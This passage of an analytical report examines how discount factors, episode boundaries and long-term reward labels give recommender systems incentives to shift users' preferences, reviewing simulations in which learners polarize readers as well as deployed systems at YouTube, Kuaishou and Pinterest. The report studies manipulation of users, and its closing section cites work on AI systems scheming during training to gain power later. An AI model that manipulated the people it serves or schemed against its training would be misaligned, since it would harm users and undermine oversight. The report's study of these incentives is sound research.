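Whether a one-step system manipulates Bob depends on when he rates its actions. In the original example, he rates each action according to the views he holds when the system takes it, so exposing him to conspiracy theories earns −100 at the first step and a one-step system leaves him alone. If the app instead asks for his rating afterwards, he is a conspiracy theorist by then and rates the exposure at 100, while leaving him alone would have earned 10. Carroll and colleagues note that a one-step system would manipulate him under this scoring.

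The same distinction applies to ordinary engagement signals. People decide whether to click before they see the linked item, so the item can't change them in time to affect that click. But watch time accumulates while the video plays, so if a long video gradually draws someone into a subject and so keeps them watching, a system with γ = 0 is rewarded for the change. The argument for myopia is therefore sound for rewards recorded before the recommendation can affect the user, and weaker for watch time, session totals and ratings given afterwards.

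Carroll and colleagues use clickbait as an example of an influence incentive at a horizon of one, but their definition of such incentives includes side effects. Under that definition, even a system rewarded only for acting at random would have an influence incentive if random recommendations happened to change people. In the narrower sense used here, myopic clickbait is not manipulation, because the system is rewarded for the click and not for the loss of trust. Clickbait therefore doesn't refute Krueger and colleagues, though it does show that a system can damage its users' trust without having any incentive to change them.

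How much this matters depends on how easily people change by accident. Farquhar and colleagues call part of a system's environment "stable" if side effects are unlikely to harm it. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because most people can think critically and are influenced from many directions. Carroll and colleagues doubt that many real settings are stable, and point out that the recommender simulation in Farquhar's own paper isn't. If they are right, removing the incentive to manipulate still leaves a good deal of harm.

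The case for longer horizons rests on the harm that a myopic recommender still causes, such as sending too many push notifications. *Should I send this notification?* (2022) explains that the best policy at γ = 0 is to send every notification, because a notification can be opened only if it is sent. Nothing in the reward discourages sending, so engineers usually add limits by hand. A longer horizon could make sending fewer the better policy even without those limits, provided that annoyed users eventually open fewer notifications or leave.

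Myopia can also greatly reduce engagement. In *Modeling Churn in Recommender Systems with Aggregated Preferences* (2025), Keinan and Ben-Porat prove that for any number, however large, there is a case where the best long-horizon policy gets at least that many times as much engagement as the myopic one. But their example of this advantage, much the same as the one in their other paper on users who leave, is a recommender that gains by driving away half its users. Higher long-run engagement is therefore weak evidence that a system treats people better.

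The best-known practical example comes from YouTube. Carroll and colleagues write that YouTube tried longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and that the test succeeded. They cite a 2019 talk by Minmin Chen, the lead author of the paper on YouTube's recommender discussed earlier. This supports the claim that a longer horizon can remove one kind of influence, but it doesn't show whether the longer horizon introduced others. Carroll and colleagues consider it an open question whether real recommenders discover harmful long-term strategies.

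### Experiments that reversed over time

Companies have found similar reversals in experiments on live services. Most of these are A/B tests, which show two versions of a service to randomly chosen groups of users and compare the results, often within days or weeks. In *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) distinguish the effect that appears during a test from the effect after a full launch, once users have changed their behaviour in response, and the short-term effect doesn't always predict the long-term one.

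Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, studied ads on Google's search page. They set out to measure ads "blindness" and "sightedness", meaning that users become less or more inclined to interact with ads. According to a later account of the research, *Focus on the Long-term* (2022), showing more ads raises revenue at first, but the additional ads are of lower quality, and over time people look at ads less, click on them less and become less likely to return. Google found that showing fewer ads earned less in the short run but more in the long run, and it cut advertising on mobile devices by 50%.

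Showing ads has the same reward structure as clickbait. Each extra ad brings in money now but makes the user less responsive to later ads. A system that chose the number of ads to maximize immediate revenue would show too many, even by the company's own standards.

Facebook found a similar pattern with notifications, according to a post by its data scientists, *Analytics at Meta* (2023). At first, sending only a few notifications seemed to improve user satisfaction but reduce usage. The team suspected that satisfied users would eventually use the app more, so it ran the experiment for a year. Usage gradually recovered, and by the end of the year people who received fewer notifications were more satisfied and used Facebook more than those who received the normal number.

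Few recommenders plan far enough ahead to learn this from their rewards. A recommender with γ = 0.99 per day gives engagement a year away less than 3% of the weight it gives engagement today. The Kuaishou system's effective horizon is about 20 visits, or about three weeks for someone who opens the app once a day. Neither recommender would give much weight to a gain that takes most of a year to appear.

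The two experiments give limited support for longer horizons. In each, people chose a few policies to compare, and the one with the better long-run result was also less intrusive. A recommender trained over a year would search through far more policies, and some of those with the best long-run results might work by building habits that users wouldn't have chosen.

We also can't assume that everything users dislike will eventually hurt the company. *Experiment Registration for The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, 2025) reports on a nine-year experiment in which Facebook showed no ads in the feeds of a random group of users. The researchers measured how much 53,083 people valued Facebook, using a deactivation experiment designed to reward honest answers. They found no significant difference between users with ads and users without. The sample was large enough for a precise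 estimate, so either ads bother people relatively little or benefits such as discovering products make up for the annoyance. This is compatible with Google's result, because people can learn to ignore ads without valuing the service any less. But if years of ads barely affect how much people value a service, even a very long horizon may give a system little reason to show fewer of them.

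## What simulations and user experiments show

The Google and Facebook experiments compared a few policies that people had designed. Researchers have mostly used simulated users to find out whether a learning system arrives at a manipulative policy by itself. They can read a simulated user's preferences directly and rerun the same user under a different policy, without harming anyone. But they have to decide how the user changes, and that decision largely sets the losses and gains that determine the break-even horizon.

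### A recommender that learns to polarize its readers

Kasirzadeh and Evans tested whether a standard algorithm would learn the manipulation available in their political news simulation. They used Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward of each action in each state and picks the action with the highest estimate. Industrial systems usually make these estimates with a neural network, but they used the older tabular version because it provably converges to the best policy. A neural network might have settled on a harmless policy even if a manipulative one earned more reward.

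The recommender picks one article at a time from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Its state consists of six counts: how many articles it has shown from each source, and how many of those the reader clicked. It has no direct information about the reader's politics. Each training episode starts with one of five readers, drawn at random, who click at these rates:

| Reader | Left-wing articles | Centrist articles | Right-wing articles |
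|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Moderate left | 30% | 25% | 10% |
| Centrist | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Moderate right | 10% | 25% | 30% |
| Strong right | 10% | 10% | 40% |

With left-wing readers, the learned policy has three phases. For about the first quarter of the 30 recommendations it shows mostly centrist and left-wing articles, and the clicks indicate what kind of reader it has. In the second quarter it shows mostly right-wing articles, which these readers seldom click but which strengthen their taste for left-wing ones. In the second half it shows mostly left-wing articles, which the readers now click more often. The policy follows the same pattern with right-wing readers, with left and right swapped.

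The centrist reader serves as a rough control, because no article can change a centrist's tastes in this simulation. The policy recommends articles that match those tastes throughout. If the opposing articles were only a leftover from random exploration, centrists should have received unpopular articles too. The policy also went through the same three phases with four new readers whose click rates had not occurred in training. Kasirzadeh and Evans repeated the training and got much the same policy each time.

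The simulation did not include a recommender trained with a lower γ or a shorter episode. It therefore shows that a far-sighted learner can find the strategy, but the evidence that the strategy needs a long horizon comes from the break-even arithmetic.

### How much the learned policy gains

Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the learned policy with a crude one that recommends the first ten articles at random and then always uses the source with the best click rate so far. The crude policy earned a similar total reward. This makes them more concerned, because training kept converging on polarization even though a policy that did not aim at it would have done about as well. The similar rewards also suggest that the incentive to manipulate users may be small.

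A rough calculation for the strong left reader, using the same average polarization effect as before (5.5% per opposing article), shows why the totals are close. Eight articles of profiling, seven opposing articles and fifteen from the reader's own side yield about 11.4 clicks. The crude policy yields about 11.7 if it settles on the right source, and less if it doesn't. But it also polarizes the reader by accident, because its ten random articles include three or four from the opposing side, which raise the reader's later click rate from 40% to about 48%. Without that increase it would get about 10 clicks, so its score is a poor measure of what a recommender can get without changing its users.

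A better baseline is a policy that profiles the reader for eight articles and then shows only articles from the reader's own side. It yields about 10.8 clicks, so deliberate polarization adds roughly 0.6, or 6%. If the recommender knew the reader's politics from the start, the gain would be 23%, as in the earlier calculation. The gain is smaller with profiling because less time is left for the shift to produce extra clicks. A real platform with years of data on a user is closer to the case where the reader's politics are known from the start.

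The same arithmetic shows how the incentive would grow with the episode, for a strong left reader whose politics the recommender knows:

| Articles in the episode | Opposing articles in the best plan | Clicks under that plan | Clicks with none | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 0% |
| 20 | 5 | 8.3 | 8.0 | 4% |
| 25 | 9 | 11.3 | 10.0 | 13% |
| 30 | 11 | 14.8 | 12.0 | 23% |

Discounting has a similar effect. With 30 articles and γ = 0.95, the best plan shows three opposing articles and gains less than 1%. The incentive therefore starts at the break-even horizon and is weak just beyond it. With enough training, tabular Q-learning will act on a gain of any size. A neural network that learns from noisy clicks could easily miss a gain of 1%, though probably not one of 23%.

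### The same users under two horizons

Carroll and colleagues (2022) trained two recommenders with the same network and the same algorithm, a widely used reinforcement learning method called PPO, but set γ = 0 for one and γ = 0.99 for the other. The news simulation lacks this comparison.

In the simulation, preferences and items are directions on a circle. Engagement is the cosine of the angle between the user's preference and the item, so it is 1 for a perfect match and −1 for an item in the opposite direction. At each step, the recommender chooses one of six mixes of content and the user picks an item from it. Users expect future feeds to resemble the current one, and they tend to adopt preferences that such feeds would satisfy.

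All users start near 130°. Around 80° and 270°, they choose less randomly and so engage more, and this effect is much stronger at 270°. Both regions therefore attract users. When recommendations are random, most users drift towards 80°. Carroll and colleagues call the tastes that develop this way "natural" preferences, because random recommendations approximate having no recommender.

They then valued the items each user chose in three ways, and averaged the totals over 1,000 simulated interactions:

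| Preferences used to value the chosen items | Myopic, γ = 0 | Long-run, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| The user's preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 |
| The user's initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 |
| The user's natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 |

Long-run training raised engagement by 31%. But the items users ended up choosing had an average value of zero when measured by their initial preferences, and a negative average value when measured by their natural preferences. The long-run recommender had concentrated users' preferences in one region, far from where they began.

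The myopic recommender pushed users towards the same region, though less strongly. Carroll and colleagues measure the distance between induced and natural preferences as the difference between the top and bottom rows, which is 3.7 for the myopic system and 8.6 for the long-run one. So a recommender with no reward for changing users' preferences still produced over 40% of the long-run system's distance. That portion is drift, as defined earlier, and only the remainder is evidence of the incentive to manipulate.

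The horizon here was also shorter than γ = 0.99 suggests. The logged interactions in the study were ten steps long. If training episodes had the same length, the reward at the last step was discounted only to 91%, and the end of the episode limited the horizon far more than the discount factor did. A change in taste has to be fast to increase reward within ten steps, and the simulated users were built to change fast.

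Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which a reinforcement learner would act on its incentive, and that real settings may differ. Their users also have to pick something from every feed and can never leave, which removes one of the main risks of showing people things they don't yet like. The experiment is good evidence that the horizon can determine whether shifts are mild or severe, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

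In another experiment, the long-run recommender trained only against a model of the users fitted to 7,500 logged interactions. When tested on the simulated users themselves, it earned less engagement than before (6.40) but scored even lower by natural preferences (−1.83). A recommender can therefore learn from records of past behaviour how to shift people's preferences, without trying anything out on them during training.

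### An audience that can't all be satisfied

In both of these simulations, the recommender gains from manipulation because some tastes yield more reward than others. *Control Strategies for Recommendation Systems in Social Networks* (Sprenger, De Pasquale and colleagues, 2024) studies a different reason to manipulate users. Its recommender shows everyone the same item, as a television news channel does, so it gains when its users agree with one another.

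In one simulation, each user's opinion on a single topic is a number between 0 and 1. Users move towards the recommended opinion and the opinions of their contacts, but remain partly attached to their original view. Engagement falls with the squared distance between the recommended opinion and each user's own. The researchers compare a myopic controller, which always recommends the current average opinion, with one that knows how opinions evolve and plans ahead.

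A two-person audience shows the difference between a myopic controller and one that gives all future steps equal weight. Ann's opinion is 0 and never changes. Ben's starts at 1, and at each step it moves to the midpoint between the last recommendation and 1. The myopic controller ends up recommending 0.33, which holds Ben at 0.67. The other controller recommends 0.20 and holds him at 0.60. It gives up some of Ben's engagement to get closer to Ann's fixed opinion because Ben's opinion shifts toward what he is shown.

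Sprenger and colleagues do not discount future engagement, but a discount factor is easy to add to this example. Ben's final opinion is then 0.64 at γ = 0.5 and 0.61 at γ = 0.9. Even at γ = 0, he moves most of the way from 1 to 0.60. The controller can shift Ben by any amount, so a slightly higher γ justifies a slightly larger shift, and there is no break-even point. As in the conspiracy example, the shift lasts only while the controller keeps renewing it.

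The paper also describes a numerical case in which the planning controller can cause drastic shifts in opinion. The controller's horizon is adjustable, but every plan has to end at the same long-run optimum. A longer horizon would therefore change the path opinions take but not where they settle, so this model can't show how the final shift depends on how far ahead a recommender plans.

### Experiments with the discount factor

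A better test would train one recommender at many values of γ, or many episode lengths, and measure how far its users' preferences move in each case. We found no study that does this. The closest studies either use a single value or measure something else.

*Adapting to Dynamic User Preferences in Recommendation Systems via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pantea, 2022), a bachelor's thesis at Delft, used a single discount factor to test SlateQ on simulated users whose interests shift as they consume content. SlateQ estimates the long-term value of a list of recommendations from the values of its items. Each user has a time budget, and high-quality items restore a little of it. A far-sighted recommender should therefore favor higher-quality items that match the user's interests slightly less well, because they lengthen the session.

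SlateQ didn't do this with γ = 0.5. It earned 9% to 14% more engagement than random recommendations, but the quality of its items was barely higher. Pantea concludes that the moderate discount factor made SlateQ behave myopically, and calls for tests of other values.

The settings make this result almost inevitable. A user has 500 units of time and spends at most about five on a typical item, so a session lasts roughly 100 items or more. The time that a good item saves only matters when the budget would otherwise have run out. At γ = 0.5, a reward 20 items away is weighted by about a millionth. The thesis therefore illustrates how short an effective horizon of two items is, but it tests only one value of γ, so it can't show at which γ the behaviour would change. Pantea also notes that engagement in the simulation depended heavily on how well items matched the user's interests, which may have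 hidden the value of quality at any γ.

Two recent papers do vary γ, though neither studies a recommender's effect on users' tastes. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyzes two small decision problems. In one, the best choice changes once, at γ = 0.5. In the other, the same branch is best at very low and very high values of γ, while the alternative is best in between. The reversals described in the previous section can therefore arise from discounting as well as from fixed horizons.

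*Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions* (2026) is closer to recommendation. It simulates patients over 730 days, and the treatments offered affect whether they stay engaged. The study compares algorithms by their regret, the reward they lose relative to the best possible policy. A myopic algorithm did well when γ was low, but a planning algorithm outperformed it as γ rose. So when present actions affect later engagement, a higher γ rewards a system for managing that engagement. The study did not examine whether patients' preferences changed as a result.

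Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, vary the reward instead. They keep the horizon infinite and adjust the weight on engagement relative to polarization and to departures from what users would have thought anyway. Opinions remain stable with suitable weights, but the recommender can destabilize them if engagement counts for too much. Whether an infinite horizon leads to harm therefore depends on the reward.

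### The influence of the training data

In all these comparisons, the horizon is a property of the training method. Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding or Manipulation*, found that the data matter too. In their framework, simulated users first rate each item separately, which establishes their initial favourites. After the users have interacted with a recommender, the framework measures how often they clicked, what share of the clicks went to those favourites, and how much their ranking of items changed.

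Zhu and colleagues count any change in users' preferences that raises clicks as manipulation, whether or not training favoured it. Their measure therefore includes drift that happens to raise clicks.

One of their simulations resembles the Delft one: items differ in hidden quality, and good items keep users on the platform for longer. The researchers wrote two policies by hand. The "unbiased" policy always follows the user's initial interests, while the "planner" recommends whatever should bring the most clicks over the remaining rounds. They then trained two ordinary click-prediction models on data that came half from each policy. One of the models takes account of what the user has recently clicked, and the other does not. After up to 20 rounds with each user, the results were:

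| Recommender | Click rate | Share of clicks on initial favourites | Change in preferences (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased policy | 36.3% | 67% | 0.002 |
| Model without recent clicks | 37.3% | 53% | 0.007 |
| Model with recent clicks | 38.3% | 32% | 0.014 |
| Planner | 38.6% | 28% | 0.020 |

The planner got fewer clicks per round than the unbiased policy for nine rounds and more from the tenth round on. The break-even horizon is longer than ten rounds, because the planner first had to make up its earlier losses. If the overall click rates weight all 20 rounds equally, it finished about half a click ahead, so it broke even between round 10 and round 20. Its advantage came mainly from users staying longer, a gain that the simple break-even formula leaves out.

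The behaviour of the two trained models is harder to explain by their horizon. Both were trained to predict clicks on the current item, with no credit for later clicks. Yet the model with more information about the user's recent behaviour had results close to the planner's in every column. It had learned from data that the planner helped to produce, so a myopic training objective didn't guarantee that it would behave like the unbiased policy.

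In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues directly varied the mix of training data. Using a model of user behaviour fitted to search logs, they collected rankings from a policy that maximized clicks and from one that followed users' initial preferences. As the share of data from the click-maximizing policy rose, the three algorithms they trained tended to get more clicks overall, with a smaller share of them on users' favourites. Some of this effect does not depend on the horizon, because it happens within a single list. For example, placing a mediocre item first can make the items around it look better.

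A last experiment used a model fitted to logs from mobile games. When all the training data came from a click-maximizing policy, adding recent clicks to the BERT4Rec model raised its click rate from 45.7% to 49.5% and cut the share on favourites from 69% to 61%. When most of the data came from the unbiased policy, the pattern reversed, and the models that ignored recent clicks shifted preferences more. An engineer who compares two algorithms on one set of logs may therefore misjudge which is more manipulative.

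Zhu and colleagues conclude that real users can be manipulated in this way, but their evidence doesn't go that far. The users in their experiments were models fitted to logs, and a policy trained to maximize clicks against such a model may partly exploit the model's errors. The size of the effect is also less clear than it looks, because the click-maximizing policy changed preferences by 0.77 in the games simulation, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the unbiased policy changed them by 0.65.

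### From simulated users to real ones

The reward lost in causing a shift, the reward gained from it and how long it lasts are all assumptions in these simulations. Kasirzadeh and Evans, for instance, took the direction of their polarization effect from research on social media but set its size themselves. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence recommenders have in practice.

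A randomized experiment that tracked engagement throughout could supply the missing numbers. One group would keep its usual feed. A second would get a feed designed to create a new taste, and then one that serves that taste. Its initial loss of clicks relative to the first group would give *c*, and its later gain would give *g*. A third group would get the same initial feed as the second and then return to its usual feed. The rate at which its behaviour reverted would give the persistence ρ without further reinforcement. The second group would show persistence while the feed keeps renewing the shift, which is the more relevant figure.

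Studies that only survey people's attitudes before and after using a feed can't replace this. They may show that the feed changed someone's mind, but a half-point change on an opinion scale can't be converted into a number of clicks. The change could even lower engagement, in which case the recommender would have no incentive to cause it.

Large platforms could easily run such an experiment. In the news simulation, one opposing article raises the click rate from 40% to 42.2%. Reliably detecting that rise would take about 7,800 recommendations per group if responses were independent, and more in practice because many responses come from the same user. A shift too small for an outside researcher to notice may be obvious in a platform's own data and large enough to influence what the recommender learns in training.

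The Google and Facebook experiments described earlier come closest to this design, because they randomized real users and followed their engagement. At Facebook, usage took most of a year to recover from the cut in notifications. Suppose it recovered steadily and matched the control group's after ten months. If it kept rising at the same pace, it would take another ten months to make up the accumulated loss, so the break-even horizon would be 20 months, or longer if usage levelled off.

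This figure supports a long horizon for one kind of change, in which people come to value a service more because it interrupts them less. It is little help in estimating how fast someone acquires a taste for a genre or a political outlook, which might take months or a single evening. For a user who sees 50 items a day, 20 months is about 30,000 items, whereas the recommender in the news simulation recovers the loss from showing an opposing article after 14. A γ of 0.99 per item, which gives an effective horizon of 100 items, would be far too low to reward interrupting users less but more than high enough to reward showing the opposing article.

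## Episode boundaries and long-term reward signals

As in the news simulation, the end of an episode can limit the horizon more than the discount factor does, because training usually ignores reward after it. Designers have defined an episode as a single slate (the list of items on one screen), a session, a day, or the user's whole time on the service.

Suppose the video app uses γ = 0.999 per item and treats each session of 20 items as an episode. If a user watches one session a day, a click a week from now is about 140 items away, and discounting alone would leave it with 87% of its value. But the episode ends after item 20, so training gives that click no weight.

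The quiz-clip plan would therefore lose clicks in the first session and get no credit for the gain in later ones, even with γ = 1, because training treats the user's tastes at the start of each episode as given.

In the music recommender that Matveev and colleagues trained, an episode is an unbroken run of recommended tracks, so a listener who searches for a song halfway through the evening starts a new episode. The search stays in the recorded history, but the tracks recommended before it get no credit for anything that happens after it. For someone who searches often, this may shorten the horizon more than the discount factor of 0.9 does.

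### True ends and cut-offs

Whether a boundary really stops the flow of value depends on how training handles the last step. Many learners use bootstrapping, which means that they estimate the value of an action from its immediate reward *r* plus their own estimate *V* of the value of the next state *s′*:

target = r + γV(s′).

The target is *r* alone at a true end, because nothing more can happen. The learner keeps the second term at a cut-off, because the interaction could have continued after the data stopped. *Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a standard programming interface for reinforcement learning, calls a true end "termination" and a cut-off "truncation". *rl-triton* (2026), a library of fast routines for graphics processors, follows the same rule by setting the value after a termination to zero and using a supplied estimate after a truncation.

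Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, used a simulated hopping robot to show how much the treatment of episode boundaries matters. They trained it in episodes of only 200 steps but bootstrapped at the time limit, and it learned to hop for at least a million steps. When they instead treated the time limit as a true end and let the robot see how much time was left, it learned to throw itself forward at the last moment. This gained a little distance, and the fall came too late to reduce its reward. Similarly, a recommender can gain a click by showing clickbait as the last item of an episode, because any harm comes too late to reduce its reward.

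For the quiz clips, too, the result reverses depending on whether the end of a 20-item session counts as a true end or a cut-off. With a true end, the plan loses about two clicks. With a cut-off, it still loses them at first, but at γ = 0.999 it then gains about 98 discounted clicks over later sessions, provided that the user stays and keeps the habit.

The value crosses the boundary in stages. Sessions earn more when the user already has the quiz habit, so the learner first raises its estimate for the state in which such a session begins. That estimate enters the target for the last quiz clip of the previous session, then the target for the clip before that, and eventually the target for the first clip. This works only if the recorded state differs between users with and without the habit. Otherwise, both get the same estimate, and there is no extra value to pass back.

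Deployed systems have used this method. In the Kuaishou recommender, Cai and colleagues set the target for a session's last request to the time until the user returns plus 0.95 times the estimate for the next session's first request. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier YouTube experiment that linked consecutive homepage visits. It discounted a visit at time t₂ relative to one at t₁ by γ^((t₂ − t₁)/c), where *c* sets the time scale. If *c* is one day, a visit a week later has a weight of γ⁷, however many videos the user watched in between.

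Ie and colleagues also capped each user's trajectory at a fixed number of days. The cap limits the data, but with bootstrapping it limits the horizon only if training sets the value at the cap to zero. Otherwise the horizon can extend past the cap, because the label for each visit includes an estimate for the next visit, and the learner fitted that estimate to labels that include an estimate for the visit after that.

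Even when an episode truly ends, a learner may still act as if it could collect rewards after the end. If it can't observe how much of the episode is left, the target for the same state is sometimes *r* alone, when the episode ends there, and sometimes *r* plus the value of future rewards, and the learner averages the two. Pardo and colleagues showed this in a small grid world with three-step episodes, where such a learner headed for the nearest goal even when it was too far to reach in time.

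A recommender could make the same error. Suppose sessions last 35 items, and the recorded state carries over between sessions but doesn't include the position within a session. About one item in 35 is the last, so the learner behaves roughly as if the user had a 34/35 chance of continuing after each item. With γ = 0.999, the combined factor is 0.970, which is above the quiz-clip threshold of 0.966. The learner would therefore favour the quiz clips, even though that plan takes more than 40 items to become worthwhile and sessions end after 35. Pardo and colleagues note that methods such as REINFORCE avoid this error because they use the reward actually collected up to the end of the episode. Matveev and colleagues use REINFORCE, so their system should not count reward from beyond the end of an episode.

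Some designers instead choose the discount factor γ to reflect the expected length of a session. The survey *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) describes this practice for slate recommenders. For a session of 20 items, this would suggest a γ of about 0.95, which still gives some weight to reward beyond the twentieth item.

Designers can also make the opposite mistake and treat a cut-off as a true end. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Learned Ranking Function*, write that earlier work on slates typically assumed no further reward from a user who leaves a slate without clicking. On YouTube, that user may well go to the home page or run a search. Their ranking system therefore scores a video by the value of a click on it minus the value of the user leaving the slate.

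A live test on YouTube set the value of leaving the watch page, where the system was making its recommendations, to zero. YouTube's main measure of long-term satisfaction fell by 0.46%, while the part of it that came from the watch page rose by 0.2%. Treating departure from the page as the end of the episode had given the system an incentive to keep users who would have found something better elsewhere on the site. Setting an episode boundary too narrowly can therefore create a new incentive to retain users.

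### Rewards that contain the future

A designer can also put the horizon into the reward. Suppose the label for a recommendation is the user's total engagement over the next *W* days. Even a learner with γ = 0 then picks the recommendation with the highest expected total over those days, because its immediate reward covers all *W* of them.

In the political news simulation, the recommender loses clicks by showing an opposing article but recovers them over the next 14 own-side articles. A label that counts clicks on the current article and the next 14 would therefore slightly favour the opposing article. For someone who reads 20 articles a day, a one-week label would credit the opposing article with about three extra clicks. An engineer who checked only the discount factor would wrongly conclude that this system was myopic.

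Training on long labels still differs from planning, because each label records the effect of one recommendation given what the system running at the time showed next. If the quiz habit takes twenty clips to form and the old system followed one quiz clip with woodworking films, the label would show no benefit from the clip. A single round of training on long labels therefore favours influence that one recommendation can achieve alone or that the existing system already continues.

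Combining long labels with a discount factor stretches the horizon further than either does alone. Suppose each label covers the current step and the next ten, and the learner also uses γ = 0.9. A click ten steps from now appears in the labels for the current action and the ten after it, so its weight is 1 + 0.9 + … + 0.9¹⁰, or about 6.9. An immediate click appears only once, with a weight of 1, so the system would give up several clicks now for one click ten steps later.

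Whether a long-term label rewards a shift in taste also depends on whether the designer measures the label or predicts it. A label measured after the recommendation includes any engagement the shift produced, but a prediction may use only features that were fixed before the user reacted. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes such a model at Spotify, which uses features of the item and the user to predict how strong a listening habit the user will form with the item. If a recommendation changed a listener in some new way, the prediction wouldn't reflect the change until engineers retrained the model on data that included it.

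A forecast can still reward a recommender for kinds of influence that have happened before. If a podcast has turned many past listeners into regulars, the model will predict that the next similar listener will form a strong habit. So a predicted label rewards the average effects of past recommendations but not new kinds of effects.

Matveev and colleagues argue that two recent reinforcement-learning recommenders, OneRec and OxygenREC, learn to agree with a reward model rather than directly optimize long-term reward. If so, their horizon depends largely on which outcomes the reward model learned to predict.

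### Pinterest's downstream rewards

*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* describes a Pinterest system meant to get people to come back more often. Return visits are rare and hard to attribute to any one recommendation, so Pinterest's engineers looked for behaviour within a session that predicts later visits.

They studied users who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4% of these users went on to be active on at least three days in each of the following two weeks. Saving items and exploring related items in depth predicted this change. Lightly browsing many categories predicted the opposite, once the engineers had adjusted for how much each person saw. They then defined three kinds of reward:

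- **Deeper sessions.** A recommendation earns credit for the saves, downloads and screenshots that follow it in the same session.
- **Shallow views.** A recommendation loses credit if the user opens the item, closes it almost at once and does nothing of value afterwards. The limit is one second for core users and half a second for others.
- **New interests.** A recommendation earns credit if the user engages with it and it is unlike anything in their established interests.

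The deeper-session reward is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, up to the last event of the session. The paper allows any γ above 0 and up to 1 but doesn't report the value used. The choice of γ probably matters less than the length of the session. From the home feed, users view an average of 4.45 more feeds before they leave, or 7.80 if they have just opened and saved an item. Each recommendation is also joined only to the user's activity on that calendar day, across all parts of the service, so a recommendation shown at 11 p.m. can be credited with at most an hour of activity.

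As written, Pinterest's objective sums these rewards again over later recommendations, which would count some saves several times. The deployed rankers, however, are ordinary prediction models. They estimate the downstream reward and the chance of an immediate click or save, then rank items by a weighted sum of the estimates. In this report's terms, they have γ = 0 and a horizon of one session.

People used the two-week horizon only when choosing the rewards. Once a ranker is in use, a save counts in full whether or not the user returns. A ranker that increased saves without bringing people back would still receive more reward.

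Pinterest tested the rewards on 1.5% of its traffic for three to four weeks. The deeper-session reward for downloads and screenshots raised successful sessions (those with at least one action, such as a save or a search) by 0.36%, and total time spent and weekly active users by about 0.1% each. The penalty for shallow views did worse at first, when it used a one-second limit for everyone. Results on the home feed improved, but longer measurement showed retention falling among less active users, and the home feed drew activity away from other parts of the service. After the engineers set separate limits, successful sessions rose by 0.16% and time spent by 0.35%.

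The reward for new interests comes closest to rewarding a change in taste. It led to a 0.18% increase in the proportion of weekly users who engage with at least two kinds of content. But the system earns the reward as soon as a user engages with an unfamiliar item, even if the interest doesn't last. Once the new interest is part of the user's profile, similar items stop earning the reward, so the system has more incentive to keep broadening people's interests than to build up any one of them. Pinterest measured only behaviour, so its results can't show whether anyone's tastes changed.

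### Horizons in other deployed systems

A recommender with γ = 0 can still be optimized for what users do after a session ends, if its reward measures that behavior. Cai and colleagues tested a simple version of the Kuaishou recommender in a simulator built from public logs, using the time until a user's next visit as the reward. With γ = 0 between sessions, users returned after an average of 2.001 days, compared with 2.036 days under a standard search over ranking weights. With γ = 0.9, which also counts later sessions, the average fell another 2%, to 1.961 days.

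In the live app, the full system eventually raised visit frequency by 0.45%. Much of the increase came between the 80th and 100th days, long after most A/B tests would have ended.

*Modeling User Retention through Generative Flow Networks* (2024) also bases a session's reward on what the user does after it ends. It treats each session as a complete trajectory, but the final reward depends on how often the user returns.

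Other systems plan only to the end of a session, which can still increase engagement. *RecoMind* (2025) reports a test on 40 million users of a video platform that compared a recommender that plans within a session with one that looks a single step ahead. Planning within the session increased the number of videos watched by 8.85% and the number watched for at least ten seconds by 15.81%. Sessions at least ten items deep became 4.7% more common, compared with 1.7% for sessions at least one item deep. The larger increase for long sessions might mean that the recommender changed users' tastes, since a plan has the most time to take effect there, but better matching of items to existing tastes could produce the same pattern. The test didn't separate the two explanations.

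The system with the longest horizon values the whole relationship between a viewer and a content author. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports that this system raised total revenue on the live-streaming feed of Kwai, a video app, by 38.64% in a test on more than 20 million users. On Kuaishou's short-video feed, the same method raised watch time by only 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%. Live-stream viewers can send gifts to authors, so their attachment to one person may be worth far more than a general taste for short videos. If so, the gain from a long horizon depends heavily on whether the service can earn money from lasting attachments.

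The published designs differ in where they stop adding up reward and in how later reward can still get in:

| System | Where the sum of reward stops | How later reward can enter |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube homepage, 2019 (Ie and colleagues) | after a fixed number of days | estimated value of the next visit |
| Kuaishou, 2023 (Cai and colleagues) | nowhere, with γ = 0.95 per session | time until the next visit, and estimated value after it |
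| YouTube ranking, 2024 (Wu and colleagues) | at the end of a logged trajectory from the past few days | value after the user leaves a slate |
| Video platform, 2025 (*RecoMind*) | at the end of the session | not at all |
| Music model, 2026 (Matveev and colleagues) | when the listener chooses a track | not at all |
| Pinterest, 2026 | at the end of the session or day | through the choice of rewards that predict return visits |

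### Intended and incentivized episodes

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) distinguishes the *intuitive episode* from the *incentivized episode*. The intuitive episode is the natural unit that the designer has chosen to call an episode, such as a chess game or a conversation. The incentivized episode is the stretch of time over which training directly penalizes a system for failing to optimize. The paper is about whether advanced AI systems might perform well in training in order to gain power later, but the distinction applies to any learner.

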